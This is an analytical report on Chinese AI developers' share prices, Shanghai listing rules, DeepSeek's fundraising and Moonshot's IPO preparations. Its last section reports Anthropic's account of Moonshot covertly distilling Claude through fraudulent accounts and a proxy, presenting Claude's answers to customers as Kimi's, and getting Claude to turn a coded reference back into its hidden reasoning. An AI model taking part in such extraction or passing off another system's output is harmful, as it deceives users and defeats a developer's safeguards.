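There is more evidence that price competition was a problem for the companies' businesses than that it caused any particular fall in their shares. Rivals were cutting prices by August, and Zhipu itself released a model at a tenth of the price of GLM-5.2. MiniMax released another small model, M3.1 Flash, on 19 October, and shares in both companies fell the next day. The timing is weak evidence that the release caused the fall, particularly as both shares had already lost more than 10% during trading on 15 October.

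The release of MiniMax's new flagship, M4, is a better test of whether investors mainly feared cheap and capable rivals, since that fear should have pushed Zhipu's shares down. M4 costs developers outside China US$0.80 per million input tokens and US$3.10 per million output tokens, according to 每日经济新闻's *股价大涨超40%！MiniMax，重磅发布* (2026). Zhipu's shares were up 20% at one point on 4 December, according to 每日经济新闻's *港股MiniMax飙升48%，智谱上涨20%* (2026).

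Investors seem at first to have taken M4 as good news for Chinese model developers in general. But by 7 December, Zhipu's shares were back near their 2 December price, while MiniMax's had risen by more than half. That is at least consistent with a worry that MiniMax will win customers from Zhipu.

### The interim results

Zhipu published its first-half results on 31 August. Revenue had grown fivefold, but gross margin had fallen by almost half. The next morning Zhipu's shares opened more than 4% lower, while the Hang Seng Tech Index opened 0.6% lower, according to 每日经济新闻. MiniMax, which also reported in August, had risen more than 16% the day before.

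The results may therefore have hurt Zhipu's shares a little and helped MiniMax's, but neither effect lasted. On the morning of 8 September both shares were down more than 6% for the day, according to 东方财富网's *港股人工智能相关个股多数走弱 MINIMAX跌近7%* (2026). They fell again on 11 September.

### Regulation and the wider market

None of the autumn falls can easily be tied to a new rule. 东方财富网's *港股大模型双雄，股价跌超5%* (2026) gives no cause for the losses of 2 October. Its reports of 20 October and 2 December, and 第一财经's reports of 16 and 25 November, also record falls without explaining them. Regulation may have affected investors' views of the companies over time, but these reports offer no evidence that it did.

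The wider market explains some of the movement. Caixin counted about HK$240 billion of Hong Kong shares that became tradable in July, so Zhipu and MiniMax were competing for buyers with many other companies whose lock-ups had ended. On the morning of 23 November, investors sold AI shares generally, though they sold Zhipu and MiniMax most heavily. 钛媒体's *港股人工智能股多数走弱，MINIMAX跌超7%* reported that the memory-chip designer GigaDevice and the AI-chip maker Biren also opened lower.

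On other days the developers moved against the market. When they fell on 11 September, the four large internet and electronics companies in the table rose. On 4 December, MiniMax gained 17%, while the optical-fibre maker YOFC lost more than 12% and Innolight, which makes optical parts for data centres, lost more than 8%. On the three December days in the table, the Hang Seng Tech Index moved 0.6% to 1.4%, while Zhipu moved 2% to 5% and MiniMax 12% to 19%. A poor market could have made the fall worse, but most of it must have a cause more specific to model developers.

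### The December rebound

MiniMax released M4 on 3 December. The model has 2.74 trillion parameters, uses 66 billion of them for each token, and can take in up to a million tokens at once. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, called it probably the best model in China but said the company gave it a score of only 50, 伊 reported.

Much of the excitement concerned chips. MiniMax adapted M4 to run on Huawei's Ascend 950DT and an Alibaba chip, which could reduce its dependence on American suppliers. It also designed the model to need less high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce in China. In *MiniMax Shares Soar 42% as Its M4 Model Runs on Huawei Chips*, Faisal (2026) described investors as betting that Chinese laboratories can build leading models on Chinese hardware. But according to 每日经济新闻, MiniMax did not train M4 on the Huawei or Alibaba chips, so the release doesn't show that a Chinese developer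 can train models without foreign chips.

MiniMax's shares rose as much as 48% on the morning of 4 December, to HK$195.80, but closed up only 17%. Trading was very heavy. now.com財經 reported that by about 10:30 a.m., investors had traded nearly HK$7 billion of MiniMax shares and more than HK$6 billion of Zhipu's. At around HK$400 a share, the Zhipu trades came to about 15 million shares, more than twice the average for a whole day in October.

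MiniMax also joined the Hang Seng China Enterprises Index on 7 December. Buying by index funds may have contributed to the rise, but it probably wasn't the main cause. These funds usually buy near the close on the last trading day before an index change. That day was 4 December, when MiniMax's shares closed much lower than they had traded in the morning.

### What analysts thought

In June, the website Bamboo Works argued in *From scarcity to execution* that investors had first paid for the scarcity of listed model developers and were now asking whether the companies could deliver. It considered the lock-up dates too simple an explanation for the falls. Its account fits the later months fairly well, because prices kept falling long after the July lock-ups ended. It is still an inference from prices, since no one has surveyed the people who sold.

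TMTPost thought companies that sell mainly to businesses could raise prices more easily than those that sell to consumers, but would then have to prove that their models were worth the money. Zhipu's price increases in the spring supported its shares at the time, but by that logic they also gave customers more reason to look at cheaper models.

Jefferies, one of the optimists, counted M4 among the best Chinese models, along with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, according to Faisal. But a good model can still be a poor business if rivals match it within months.

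JPMorgan made a more direct case for Zhipu in June, when it raised its revenue forecasts. Zhipu's market value was then roughly 200 times the bank's 2026 revenue forecast, and by December it was about 30 times. Anyone who still believes the forecast should find the shares far more attractive at that level, but the forecast depends on a very strong second half of the year.

Even after the fall, both companies are expensive relative to their sales, and investors still expect very fast growth from both. On 7 December, Zhipu was worth about 75 times its annual sales and MiniMax about 34 times, if revenue from the first half of 2026 is doubled to estimate a full year.

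## Shanghai's rules for AI developers and DeepSeek's listing plans

On 17 June 2026, the Shanghai Stock Exchange opened its technology board, the STAR Market, to large-model developers with no profit and little revenue. Zhipu and MiniMax had disclosed plans for second listings there about two weeks earlier. DeepSeek, which had just taken its first outside investment, reportedly began preparing for a Shanghai IPO within a month. Zhipu is the furthest along of the three, but it still needs approval from the exchange and the CSRC, and its lower share price has made its original plan harder to carry out.

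### A listing standard first used by drug developers

The STAR Market's fifth listing standard requires neither profit nor revenue. A company does need an expected market value of at least RMB 4 billion (US$591 million), according to Shen's *Shanghai charts IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US*. *科创板第五套标准拟扩容AI大模型 “梁文锋们”要来了* (21世纪经济报道, 2026) explains that it also needs state approval for its main business or product, a large potential market and some interim results. A drug developer must have permission to begin phase II clinical trials of at least one core product.

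All 20 companies that had listed under this standard by mid-2025 developed new drugs. The standard suits them because regulators decide at each stage of testing whether a drug may go further, so investors can see progress years before any sales. Language models have no such official checkpoints. The CSRC extended the standard to AI, commercial spaceflight and low-altitude aviation in June 2025, but AI companies still didn't know what would count as an interim result.

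Wu Qing, the CSRC's chairman, announced the extension to large models at a forum on 17 June 2026. The exchange's detailed rules are in guideline No. 10, which has 15 articles.

### What guideline No. 10 requires

A company's main business must be developing its own large models, or selling model services or applications. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Issues Review Guidelines on the Application of the Fifth Set* (2026) confirms that the rules cover both general-purpose models and models for a single industry. A company that only builds applications on other developers' models might meet the main-business condition but would struggle to meet the technical ones.

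Under guideline No. 10, the applicant must have a clear technical advantage and major research results, or be leading one of the state's priority AI projects. It has to argue in its prospectus that its technology leads the industry, using evidence such as:

- new algorithms or other advances in core technology
- the size, complexity and abilities of its models
- their robustness and safety
- progress on agents and on models that handle images, sound or video
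- rankings over the past year in leading Chinese and foreign evaluations
- its ability to obtain and manage data, and to keep improving its models

The guideline names no benchmarks and sets no minimum rank, so a developer can emphasise the rankings where it does best. The main check is the sponsor, which must verify the evidence and give an opinion on it. Safety also counts towards a developer's technical standing, but no particular test result would disqualify a model.

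The most concrete condition, on interim results, requires the company to have released at least one large model product that customers use on a large scale by the time it applies. The company must support this with the number of users or devices at the end of the accounting period, recent use of its models, download rankings in the main AI communities, and examples of use in real businesses. Download rankings help developers that release open weights, such as Zhipu and DeepSeek, because people can use their models heavily without paying the developer.

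The guideline doesn't define "large scale", so two reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether a model's use qualifies. The exchange's guideline No. 9, for rocket companies, is much clearer. It requires an applicant to have put a payload into orbit with a medium or large rocket that uses reusable technology.

The company must also rank near the top of its industry, have a clear plan for making money, and have completed the official assessments and registrations needed to offer its models to the public. It must comply with Chinese rules on national security, data, privacy, intellectual property and online content, and with rules on technology exports and cross-border data if it operates abroad. MiniMax would probably have to explain its unresolved copyright cases here. The same conditions would apply to Moonshot, which has reportedly also shown interest in a Shanghai listing.

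### How Shanghai's rules differ from Chapter 18C

| | Shanghai: fifth standard and guideline No. 10 | Hong Kong: Chapter 18C |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum market value | RMB 4 billion (about HK$4.6 billion) | HK$4 billion, or HK$8 billion if revenue is below HK$250 million |
| Revenue | No minimum | No minimum, but stricter terms below HK$250 million |
| Product | At least one model released and in large-scale use | No equivalent usage test |
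| Research spending | No minimum in the guideline | 15% to 50% of operating expenditure, depending on revenue |
| Experienced outside investors | An important consideration, with no minimum stake | Benchmark of two to five investors who invested at least a year earlier and hold 10% or have put in HK$1.5 billion |
| Plan for making money | Required of every applicant | Companies below HK$250 million of revenue must show how they will reach it |

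A developer with almost no revenue could list in Shanghai at little more than half the market value it would need in Hong Kong. But it is harder for a company to predict whether it will qualify in Shanghai, because most of the conditions there depend on judgments about its technology and industry standing, while it can check most of Hong Kong's tests against its own accounts.

Shanghai is also less specific about outside investors. In its drafting notes, the exchange calls investment by experienced professional institutions an important consideration, but the guideline sets no minimum stake or holding period for them.

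That difference matters for DeepSeek, whose first outside investors arrived in June 2026. Under the Hong Kong benchmark, it would normally have to wait until about June 2027 to apply through Chapter 18C. Hong Kong's ordinary route has no such wait but has a revenue test, and DeepSeek doesn't publish its revenue.

### Zhipu's second listing

A company that wants to list in mainland China first goes through tutoring, in which a brokerage prepares the company's managers and internal controls for the duties of a listed company. The regulator checks this work, and the company then applies to the exchange. After the exchange reviews the application, the company registers the offering with the CSRC.

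Zhipu was already in pre-IPO tutoring for Shanghai's STAR Market when it listed in Hong Kong. It added Guotai Haitong as a tutoring brokerage in February, and CICC, which ran its Hong Kong offering, later withdrew as a tutoring brokerage. On 17 June the CSRC's website showed that the tutoring had reached the acceptance stage, according to 财新网's *智谱科创板IPO辅导验收 新模型刺激市值破9300亿港元* (2026).

On the same day, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model and the exchange published guideline No. 10. Zhipu's shares rose 12.6% that day and 26.1% the next. The model was probably the main reason, but better prospects for a Shanghai listing may have contributed.

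Zhipu's board had approved the plan on 1 June. Knowledge Atlas' *Proposed Issue of A Shares and Listing on the Sci-Tech Board* (2026) describes a sale of A shares, which trade on mainland exchanges in renminbi. The new shares would make up between 2% and 8% of the enlarged company, before an over-allotment option of up to 15%. Zhipu wanted RMB 15 billion for three purposes:

- RMB 12 billion for developing general-purpose models
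- RMB 2 billion for the platform through which customers use them
- RMB 1 billion for working capital

Bamboo Works' *Listed less than half a year, Knowledge Atlas seeks A-share return* pointed out that this was more than three times what Zhipu had raised in its Hong Kong IPO. Existing shareholders don't plan to sell in the offering, so all the money would go to the company. A Shanghai listing would probably also let the owners of Zhipu's 224.5 million unlisted shares sell them there after a further lock-up.

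Zhipu's Hong Kong shares initially fell 7% to HK$1,363 during trading after the announcement of the plan. *Zhipu AI Hong Kong shares fall on Shanghai's Sci-Tech Board listing plan*, a Reuters report on Stockopedia, attributed the fall to worries about dilution. At the price before the fall, Zhipu could have raised RMB 15 billion by selling about 12 million shares, less than 3% of the company.

Zhipu could now issue about 40 million shares within the 8% limit. At the December price of HK$340 each, or about RMB 294, they would raise roughly RMB 12 billion, or about RMB 13.7 billion with the over-allotment option. Even if it used the whole option, Zhipu would reach RMB 15 billion only if Shanghai investors paid nearly 10% more than the Hong Kong price. They might well do so, because many companies' shares cost more on the mainland than in Hong Kong.

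Zhipu also needs the money less than it did in June. Its July share sale in Hong Kong raised about RMB 27 billion, nearly twice what it wanted to raise in Shanghai. It can wait for a better price, but the shareholders' approval of 22 June lasts only 12 months.

In early July some media reported that Zhipu had withdrawn from tutoring for its A-share listing. Zhipu denied this in its *Clarification Announcement* (Knowledge Atlas, 2026), saying the tutoring was complete and the articles appeared to involve "malicious market speculation". CICC's withdrawal as a tutor may have caused the confusion. *智谱回应“A股上市辅导撤回”传闻* (可杨, 2026) also reported the denial, which came the day before the lock-up on Zhipu's cornerstone investors ended.

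Zhipu appears to have announced no further step by early December. It still has to pass the exchange's review and register with the CSRC, the two steps remaining in June according to *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”；美图推出8款AI新品* (可杨, 2026).

### MiniMax's second listing

MiniMax started later, signing a tutoring agreement with CITIC Securities on 29 May, according to Caixin's *MiniMax Eyes Shanghai Listing as China AI Firms Chase Capital* (2026). The article gave high computing costs, continuing losses and the hope of a higher valuation on the mainland as reasons for such listings. Asked that week when MiniMax would make a profit, Yan Junjie said the industry's priority was still faster development, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026).

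Zhipu had set a size and a budget for its share sale, but on 31 May MiniMax described its plan only as a preliminary proposal. It had hired advisers to help assess whether it qualified for the STAR Market. KrASIA's *MiniMax explores Star Market listing after Hong Kong debut* noted that any firm proposal would need further approval from the board and, where applicable, shareholders.

MiniMax's shares fell almost 16% to HK$708 on 1 June, the next trading day, according to Yicai's *MiniMax Plunges as Chinese ‘AI Tiger’ Readies Secondary Listing in Shanghai*. MiniMax also introduced an unpopular change to its token pricing that day, so the Shanghai plan may not explain the whole fall.

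MiniMax's Cayman structure and its founder's extra votes are a further obstacle, because they leave it with more to settle with mainland regulators than Zhipu has. It can raise money much faster in Hong Kong. MiniMax's *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026) asked shareholders to renew the directors' authority to issue new shares, after the July share and bond sales had used up most of that authority.

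### DeepSeek's first outside money

DeepSeek relied on Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund for almost three years, while its rivals raised money repeatedly. It opened its first outside funding round in April 2026 and completed it in June.

Liang was also the largest investor in that round, contributing RMB 20 billion of roughly RMB 50 billion. The other investors included Tencent, the battery maker CATL, the online retailer JD.com, the games company NetEase and the investment firm IDG Capital.

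According to 字母榜's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* (2026), most of these investors put their money into a partnership that Liang controls, which then invested in DeepSeek. They have no votes or board seats and can't sell for five years. A state fund for the AI industry was the exception and received voting shares. Liang also required checks on the people and institutions behind each investing fund, so that no unknown party could acquire a stake.

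### From the July reports to the October round

In mid-July, TechNode's *DeepSeek may file mainland IPO application this year* (2026) reported that DeepSeek had begun preparing for a mainland IPO. According to foreign press reports summarised by 字母榜, DeepSeek was talking to accountants and banks and planned to finish its financial statements by the end of December. It would apply in late 2026 or early 2027 and hoped to list in 2027.

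DeepSeek was also seeking a second funding round, a month after the first. It aimed to raise at least RMB 10 billion, and possibly several times that, at a pre-money valuation of at least RMB 480 billion.

In September DeepSeek hired CITIC Securities, which is also tutoring MiniMax, to prepare a STAR Market listing. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026) attributes this to two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. They said DeepSeek wanted to begin the IPO process in 2026 but hadn't decided on the size, date or valuation. DeepSeek also reportedly hired its first finance chief that month, which fits with preparing accounts for public investors.

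By then the second round had grown to RMB 50 billion and was almost complete, according to 金融界's *传DeepSeek聘请中信证券筹备科创板IPO 计划今年启动IPO进程* (2026). The new investors included an investment firm linked to the chipmaker SMIC, the private equity firms Boyu and CPE, and state funds from the city of Hefei. Tencent and CATL invested again.

On 22 October the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepSeek had completed a US$15 billion funding round, nearly double its original target, and was speeding up preparations to list early in 2027. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) relayed the report, which did not include a valuation.

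### How much DeepSeek raised, and at what valuation

The table converts the reported figures at about RMB 6.77 to the dollar.

| Source | Round | Money raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21世纪经济报道, June | First | Over RMB 50 billion (US$7.4 billion) | Possibly over RMB 400 billion (US$59 billion), post-money |
| 字母榜, July | First | RMB 51 billion (US$7.5 billion) | US$52 billion (RMB 352 billion), post-money |
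| 金融界, September | First | RMB 50 billion (US$7.4 billion) | Over RMB 350 billion (US$52 billion), post-money |
| 字母榜, July | Second, planned | At least RMB 10 billion (US$1.5 billion) | At least RMB 480 billion (US$71 billion), pre-money |
| 金融界, September | Second, nearly complete | RMB 50 billion (US$7.4 billion) | RMB 500 billion (US$74 billion), pre-money |
| TechNode, October | Probably second | US$15 billion (RMB 102 billion) | Not given |

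The three reports give similar figures for the size of the first round, and two put the post-money valuation at about RMB 350 billion. The third report's figure of RMB 400 billion could come from mistaking RMB 350 billion for the pre-money valuation and adding the RMB 50 billion raised.

The US$15 billion (about RMB 102 billion) that the Journal reported in October seems more likely to be the second round alone than both rounds together. The Journal described a single round that had nearly doubled its target, which fits a second round that grew from about RMB 50 billion to RMB 100 billion. DeepSeek would then have raised about RMB 150 billion in all. However, the figure is also close to the total of the two rounds as reported in September, so the Journal may have combined them.

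If the pre-money valuation stayed at RMB 500 billion, DeepSeek was worth about RMB 600 billion (US$89 billion) after a round of that size, or RMB 550 billion (US$81 billion) if the round was half as large. 字母榜 suggested in July that the post-money valuation might pass US$100 billion. With a pre-money valuation of US$71 billion, DeepSeek would have had to raise about US$29 billion to reach US$100 billion, far more than any of these reports describe.

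Even the RMB 500 billion figure is more than two and a half times the combined market value of Zhipu and MiniMax on 7 December. The private investors agreed to their price before much of the autumn fall in those shares, and Zhipu has lost nearly half its value since 9 October. Public investors will be able to compare DeepSeek with both listed companies, and they may not accept the private valuation.

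### Why DeepSeek wants to list

DeepSeek reportedly needs new capital for computing, developing models, and hiring and keeping researchers. It plans to build its own data centres and buy more AI chips, and it may be designing its own chip to depend less on Nvidia. 字母榜 estimated that DeepSeek's spending on chips could exceed RMB 10 billion.

DeepSeek probably doesn't need money from an IPO in early 2027. It already has a lot for a company of about 300 people, and RMB 100 billion would pay for more than 20 years of research at the rate Zhipu spent in the first half of 2026. Large data centres cost far more than that, however. ByteDance, which owns TikTok and is one of DeepSeek's main rivals, plans to invest RMB 200 billion in 2026 alone. If DeepSeek tried to build on a similar scale, it could spend what it has raised within a few years.

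Keeping staff may be the more urgent reason for DeepSeek to list. 金融界 reported that some of its core researchers have left for ByteDance, Xiaomi and other competitors, and on 7 September the company announced it would hire another 150 people. Researchers at a private company may own valuable shares but have few chances to sell them. A listing would give those shares a market price and let their owners sell them once any lock-up ended. That could help DeepSeek compete with the pay at larger companies, although researchers who have sold valuable shares also have less financial reason to stay.

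DeepSeek's managers told potential investors in the second round that the company would keep focusing on advanced research rather than products for quick sales. Liang's control makes that promise credible while DeepSeek is private. The promise may be harder to keep once the company is listed, since guideline No. 10 requires a clear plan for making money and rules out companies whose commercial prospects are plainly inadequate. DeepSeek already charges developers for its models, so it can probably satisfy the exchange, but it would also have to publish regular accounts and explain low revenue to shareholders.

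字母榜 argues that Liang will have to give up some control. DeepSeek will certainly have to explain the investment partnership to regulators, who will want to know who owns what and when each investor may sell. But Liang could keep a majority of the shares. Bloomberg estimated Liang's stake at about 78% after the first round. If Liang bought nothing in the second round and DeepSeek then sold 10% of itself in an IPO, Liang would still own between 58% and 64%, depending on the size of the second round.

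### Can DeepSeek list in early 2027?

DeepSeek appears not to have registered for tutoring or filed a listing application by early December. Zhipu's tutoring lasted from at least January until June, and almost six months later Zhipu still hasn't announced an application. To list early in 2027, DeepSeek would have to finish its 2026 accounts, then complete tutoring, the exchange's review and registration with the CSRC in a few months.

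The regulators could move faster for DeepSeek. 字母榜 wrote that guideline No. 10 seemed tailor-made for the company, and Chinese officials have good reason to want the country's best-known AI developer listed at home. The July timetable, with an application around the end of 2026 and a listing in 2027, still looks more realistic than the one reported in October.

The size of the offering could also affect its date. In a Reuters column from the spring, Lockett noted that the memory-chip maker ChangXin and the robot maker Unitree together planned to raise at least US$5 billion on the STAR Market, more than double the total raised there so far that year. If DeepSeek sold just a 5% stake at a valuation of RMB 550 billion, it would raise about US$4 billion, nearly as much as ChangXin sought. Zhipu wants another US$2.2 billion from the same investors, so the exchange may prefer to keep the two offerings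 some months apart.

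## Moonshot AI's preparations for a Hong Kong listing

Moonshot AI reportedly filed a confidential application on 2 September 2026 to list in Hong Kong, and reportedly hopes to raise as much as US$5 billion in the first quarter of 2027. The company has confirmed neither the application nor the target. Almost everything known about its plans comes from unnamed people who spoke to journalists, and their accounts differ on the date and size of the offering.

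Moonshot also has two problems that Zhipu and MiniMax did not have when they listed. It has had to replace its offshore holding company with a mainland one, and in September China's internet regulator was investigating whether its users' data had reached an American competitor.

| Date in 2026 | What the press reported | Amount sought | Expected listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 July | Moonshot asks its shareholders to approve a Hong Kong listing | – | Possibly within six months |
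| 3 August | Application possible in August, denied the same day | About $3 billion | – |
| 8 August | Restructuring under way, application planned by 30 September | – | End of 2026 or first quarter of 2027 |
| 2 September | Confidential application filed | – | – |
| 4 September | More banks named | $3 billion in one report, up to $5 billion in another | 2026, in the second report |
| 10 September | Shanghai considered as a second listing | – | First quarter of 2027 at the earliest |
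| 22 September | Chinese regulator investigating Moonshot and DeepSeek | – | – |
| 6 and 7 October | New private valuation of about $50 billion | Up to $5 billion | First quarter of 2027 |

### Revenue and Kimi K3

Moonshot's annual recurring revenue rose from $200 million in April to $300 million in June. The company decided that the time was right to list because of the June figure, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). If each figure is one month's income multiplied by twelve, Moonshot took in about $17 million in April and $25 million in June, and roughly $62 million over the second quarter.

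DoNews' *月之暗面拟赴港沪两地上市，估值约500亿美元*, an automatically written news brief, gives Moonshot's expected recurring revenue as $1 billion at the end of 2026. Recurring revenue grew by about 22% a month between April and June, and six more months at that rate would bring it to just over $1 billion. It would reach that level only if growth did not slow, and Moonshot was already short of computing power in July.

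The shortage followed the release of Kimi K3 in the middle of that month. Moonshot said the model beat every rival on overall capability except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. *Moonshot reportedly eyes IPO after Kimi K3 success* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that demand was so high that the company stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions within days. Investors could see this as evidence of strong demand or of Moonshot's inability to meet it.

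Moonshot could work around part of the shortage by letting other companies run the model. It was discussing revenue-sharing agreements with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to host K3, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot Files Confidential Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). The cloud companies would supply the chips, and Moonshot would earn less on each token but would not have to pay for the computing. K3's weights are public, so any company with enough hardware can run it, and the amount a cloud company would agree to pay depends heavily on what the model's licence lets it do for free.

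### The funding rounds of 2026

Press reports differ on Moonshot's valuation in July. In mid-July it was finishing a round that might value it at more than $30 billion. Jiang (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI accelerates fundraising push ahead of planned IPO*, reported on 22 July, citing one source, that the round had closed at a $30 billion valuation. DoNews' *月之暗面秘密递交港股A1上市申请* (2026), another automatically written brief, gives a post-money valuation of $35 billion and an investment of more than $3.5 billion. In October Kitson (2026), in *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO*, gave a valuation of $31.5 billion for a round completed earlier in the summer.

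The last two figures are probably the same valuation before and after the new money, since $31.5 billion plus $3.5 billion is $35 billion. The $30 billion in the July reports could then be a rounded pre-money figure.

Moonshot began another round almost immediately, which DoNews thought might be its last before the IPO. 杨 relayed a report that the company had told investors the round would close on 27 August. It seems to have taken longer, because DoNews reported on 2 September that Moonshot was still raising the money, at a pre-money valuation of $50 billion. In early October, Kitson wrote that a recent round had valued the company at about $50 billion. The reports do not give the amount raised, so the post-money valuation is unknown.

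A pre-money valuation of $50 billion is 43% above July's post-money valuation of $35 billion, so investors who bought in July made a paper gain in about two months. Over that period, Moonshot showed that K3 was popular but published no accounts.

Moonshot had raised more than $5.5 billion by early September, according to China Money Network, so the July round probably supplied well over half of the total. Recent investors included the food-delivery company Meituan, the state-owned telecoms operator China Mobile and the private equity firm CPE. China Mobile's investment also matters because Moonshot was looking for state-backed shareholders who might help it win approval for the listing.

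### From the shareholder resolution to the application

In July, according to ChinaTechNews, Moonshot sent its investors a shareholder resolution asking them to approve a Hong Kong listing. This was the first firm sign of an IPO, and it makes the July reports more reliable than ordinary talk of a company "considering" one. The people who described the resolution thought Moonshot could list within six months, or by about mid-January 2027.

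On 3 August, a report relayed by 东方财富网 said Moonshot could apply for a Hong Kong listing as early as that month and raise about $3 billion. A denial followed within hours. TechNode's *Insider says report of Moonshot AI filing for Hong Kong IPO* (2026) attributed the denial to a person familiar with the matter, while the headline of 香港商報's *月之暗面否認本月內提交香港IPO申請* (2026) attributed it to Moonshot.

The denial concerned only an application in August, not the plan to list, and it proved accurate by a margin of two days.

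杨 (2026), in *消息称月之暗面将完成Pre-IPO融资，正调整公司架构*, summarised two further reports on 8 August. Two people told the Financial Times that the listing might have to wait until 2027, while a third thought it could come sooner if Moonshot settled its regulatory problems. A Chinese outlet that specialises in IPOs gave a timetable with an application by 30 September and a listing at the end of 2026 or in the first quarter of 2027.

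The Chinese outlet LatePost then reported on 2 September that Moonshot had applied for a Hong Kong listing. TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026) specified an A1 application, the form that formally starts the listing process. Moonshot declined to comment and said it had nothing to disclose for now, according to DoNews. It would have good reason to answer that way even if it had filed confidentially, so the response doesn't settle whether the report is true.

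If the date is right, Moonshot also had to file with the CSRC by about 7 September. Because the application is confidential, investors still have no audited revenue or loss figures and no shareholder list to help them assess the $50 billion valuation.

### How much Moonshot wants to raise

The amount Moonshot reportedly sought to raise rose from about $3 billion to as much as $5 billion, but its plan may not have changed. China Money Network still gave $3 billion on 4 September, the same day that 金融界's *月之暗面据悉计划今年在香港进行IPO 寻求募资至多50亿美元* (2026) gave a maximum of $5 billion. The two sources could easily have been describing the same plan, one giving a working figure and the other the upper limit. Kitson also gave $5 billion in October as the most the company might hope to raise.

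金融界 also reported that Bank of America was the offering's overall coordinator, the bank that leads the search for buyers and advises on the price. CICC, Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs were working on it too.

At a pre-money valuation of $50 billion, Moonshot would sell a stake of about 5.7% to raise $3 billion, or about 9.1% to raise $5 billion. The larger stake is closer to what Zhipu and MiniMax sold in their January IPOs. Even the $3 billion offering would raise more than twice as much as those two IPOs combined.

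A $5 billion offering would also be large for Hong Kong as a whole. Companies raised $41.2 billion in the city between January and mid-August, according to China Money Network, and the offering would equal about an eighth of that.

### The Shanghai option

On 10 September the South China Morning Post reported that Moonshot might list in Shanghai as well as Hong Kong. The report cited two people familiar with the matter and said the aims were to raise more money and gain a higher profile, according to 新浪's summary, *消息称月之暗面考虑港沪两地双重上市* (2026). DoNews described Hong Kong as the first step and Shanghai's STAR Market as a later one.

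*Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (Ruberry, 2026) mentions the company's need for cash and the long queue of IPOs in Hong Kong as possible reasons for a dual listing. DoNews adds the weak performance of AI shares in Hong Kong. The need for cash is the most convincing reason, because a Shanghai listing after the Hong Kong one would not shorten Moonshot's wait in the queue, although it would let the company raise less in Hong Kong and the rest on the mainland.

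Moonshot would have to meet Shanghai's conditions for large-model developers, and K3's heavy use should help it do so. For a simple listing of A shares, it would also need to be a mainland company, which it was already trying to become.

### Moving the company to the mainland

Moonshot raised dollars from international investors through an offshore entity. DoNews describes the arrangement as a variable interest entity (VIE) structure, in which an offshore company controls a Chinese business through contracts rather than shares.

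MiniMax listed in January 2026 with a Cayman Islands parent. But The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* linked Moonshot's overhaul to new rules from Chinese regulators, and China Money Network wrote that the company had to move its legal home onshore to get approval. Officials thus appear to have asked more of Moonshot in the summer than of MiniMax a few months earlier.

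According to the Financial Times report that 杨 summarised, Moonshot was bringing in several important state-backed investors while it restructured, in the hope that regulators would let the listing proceed. Officials can supervise a mainland parent with state-backed shareholders more easily than a Cayman company owned mostly by foreign funds. This is a likely motive for the restructuring, though no regulator appears to have given it publicly in Moonshot's case.

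Moonshot has not published its plan for the move. Companies that take apart a structure of this kind usually go through these steps:

1. The shareholders choose the Chinese company that will list. It is normally the one that already employs the staff and holds the licences.
2. Each investor in the offshore company either takes an equivalent stake in the Chinese company or sells out. An investor who sells needs a buyer, and the money often comes from new mainland shareholders.
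3. The offshore and Chinese companies cancel the contracts that connected them.
4. The offshore company transfers whatever else belongs to the business, such as patents, cash and foreign subsidiaries. Employees exchange their options over offshore shares for rights in the Chinese company.
5. The Chinese company becomes a joint stock company, the legal form it needs to issue H shares.

The second step is usually the hardest. For example, a foreign fund with 2% of Moonshot would have had a stake worth $700 million at the July valuation of $35 billion. If the fund wants to leave, someone must raise that sum, agree with it on a price while the company's value is rising quickly, pay any tax due and get the money out of China under its currency controls. If the fund wants to stay, it needs permission to hold shares in the Chinese company directly, and China limits foreign ownership in some internet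 businesses.

Reports differ on how far Moonshot has got with the overhaul. In early September, The Information and China Money Network described it as already done. A week later, DoNews wrote that Moonshot had not finished it and would have to do so before listing. Both accounts could be true if Moonshot had made the main decisions but still had some transfers to complete. An automatically written brief is weak evidence, but Moonshot would have had little reason to delay its application until every transfer was complete.

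After the move, foreign shareholders who stay would own part of the Chinese business itself, a stronger claim than one based on contracts, but they would face the same one-year ban on selling as Zhipu's early investors. If Moonshot listed in March 2027, its venture investors could not sell until March 2028, while some of MiniMax's could sell after six months.

New investors would buy H shares, as Zhipu's did, rather than shares in a Cayman company like MiniMax. The change may make it harder for Yang Zhilin to keep control through shares with extra votes, as MiniMax's founder does. After several years of selling stakes to investors, he may need a voting pact like the one between Zhipu's founders.

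### The American accusations

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has twice accused Moonshot of copying its work. In February it said that Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). It said the purpose was distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often distill their own models, but Anthropic objects to others covertly distilling Claude against its terms of service.

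The second accusation was far more detailed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, attributes more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot. It describes the method as follows:

- A customer sent a request to Kimi. Moonshot silently forwarded it to Claude through a proxy service and showed the customer Claude's answer as though Kimi had written it.
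- Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training.
- Claude does not reveal its full reasoning in such exchanges. It returns a coded reference to it. Moonshot opened a new session, presented the reference and got Claude to turn it back into the full text.
- Moonshot then used the recovered reasoning, along with some that it had obtained in other ways, to train its own models.

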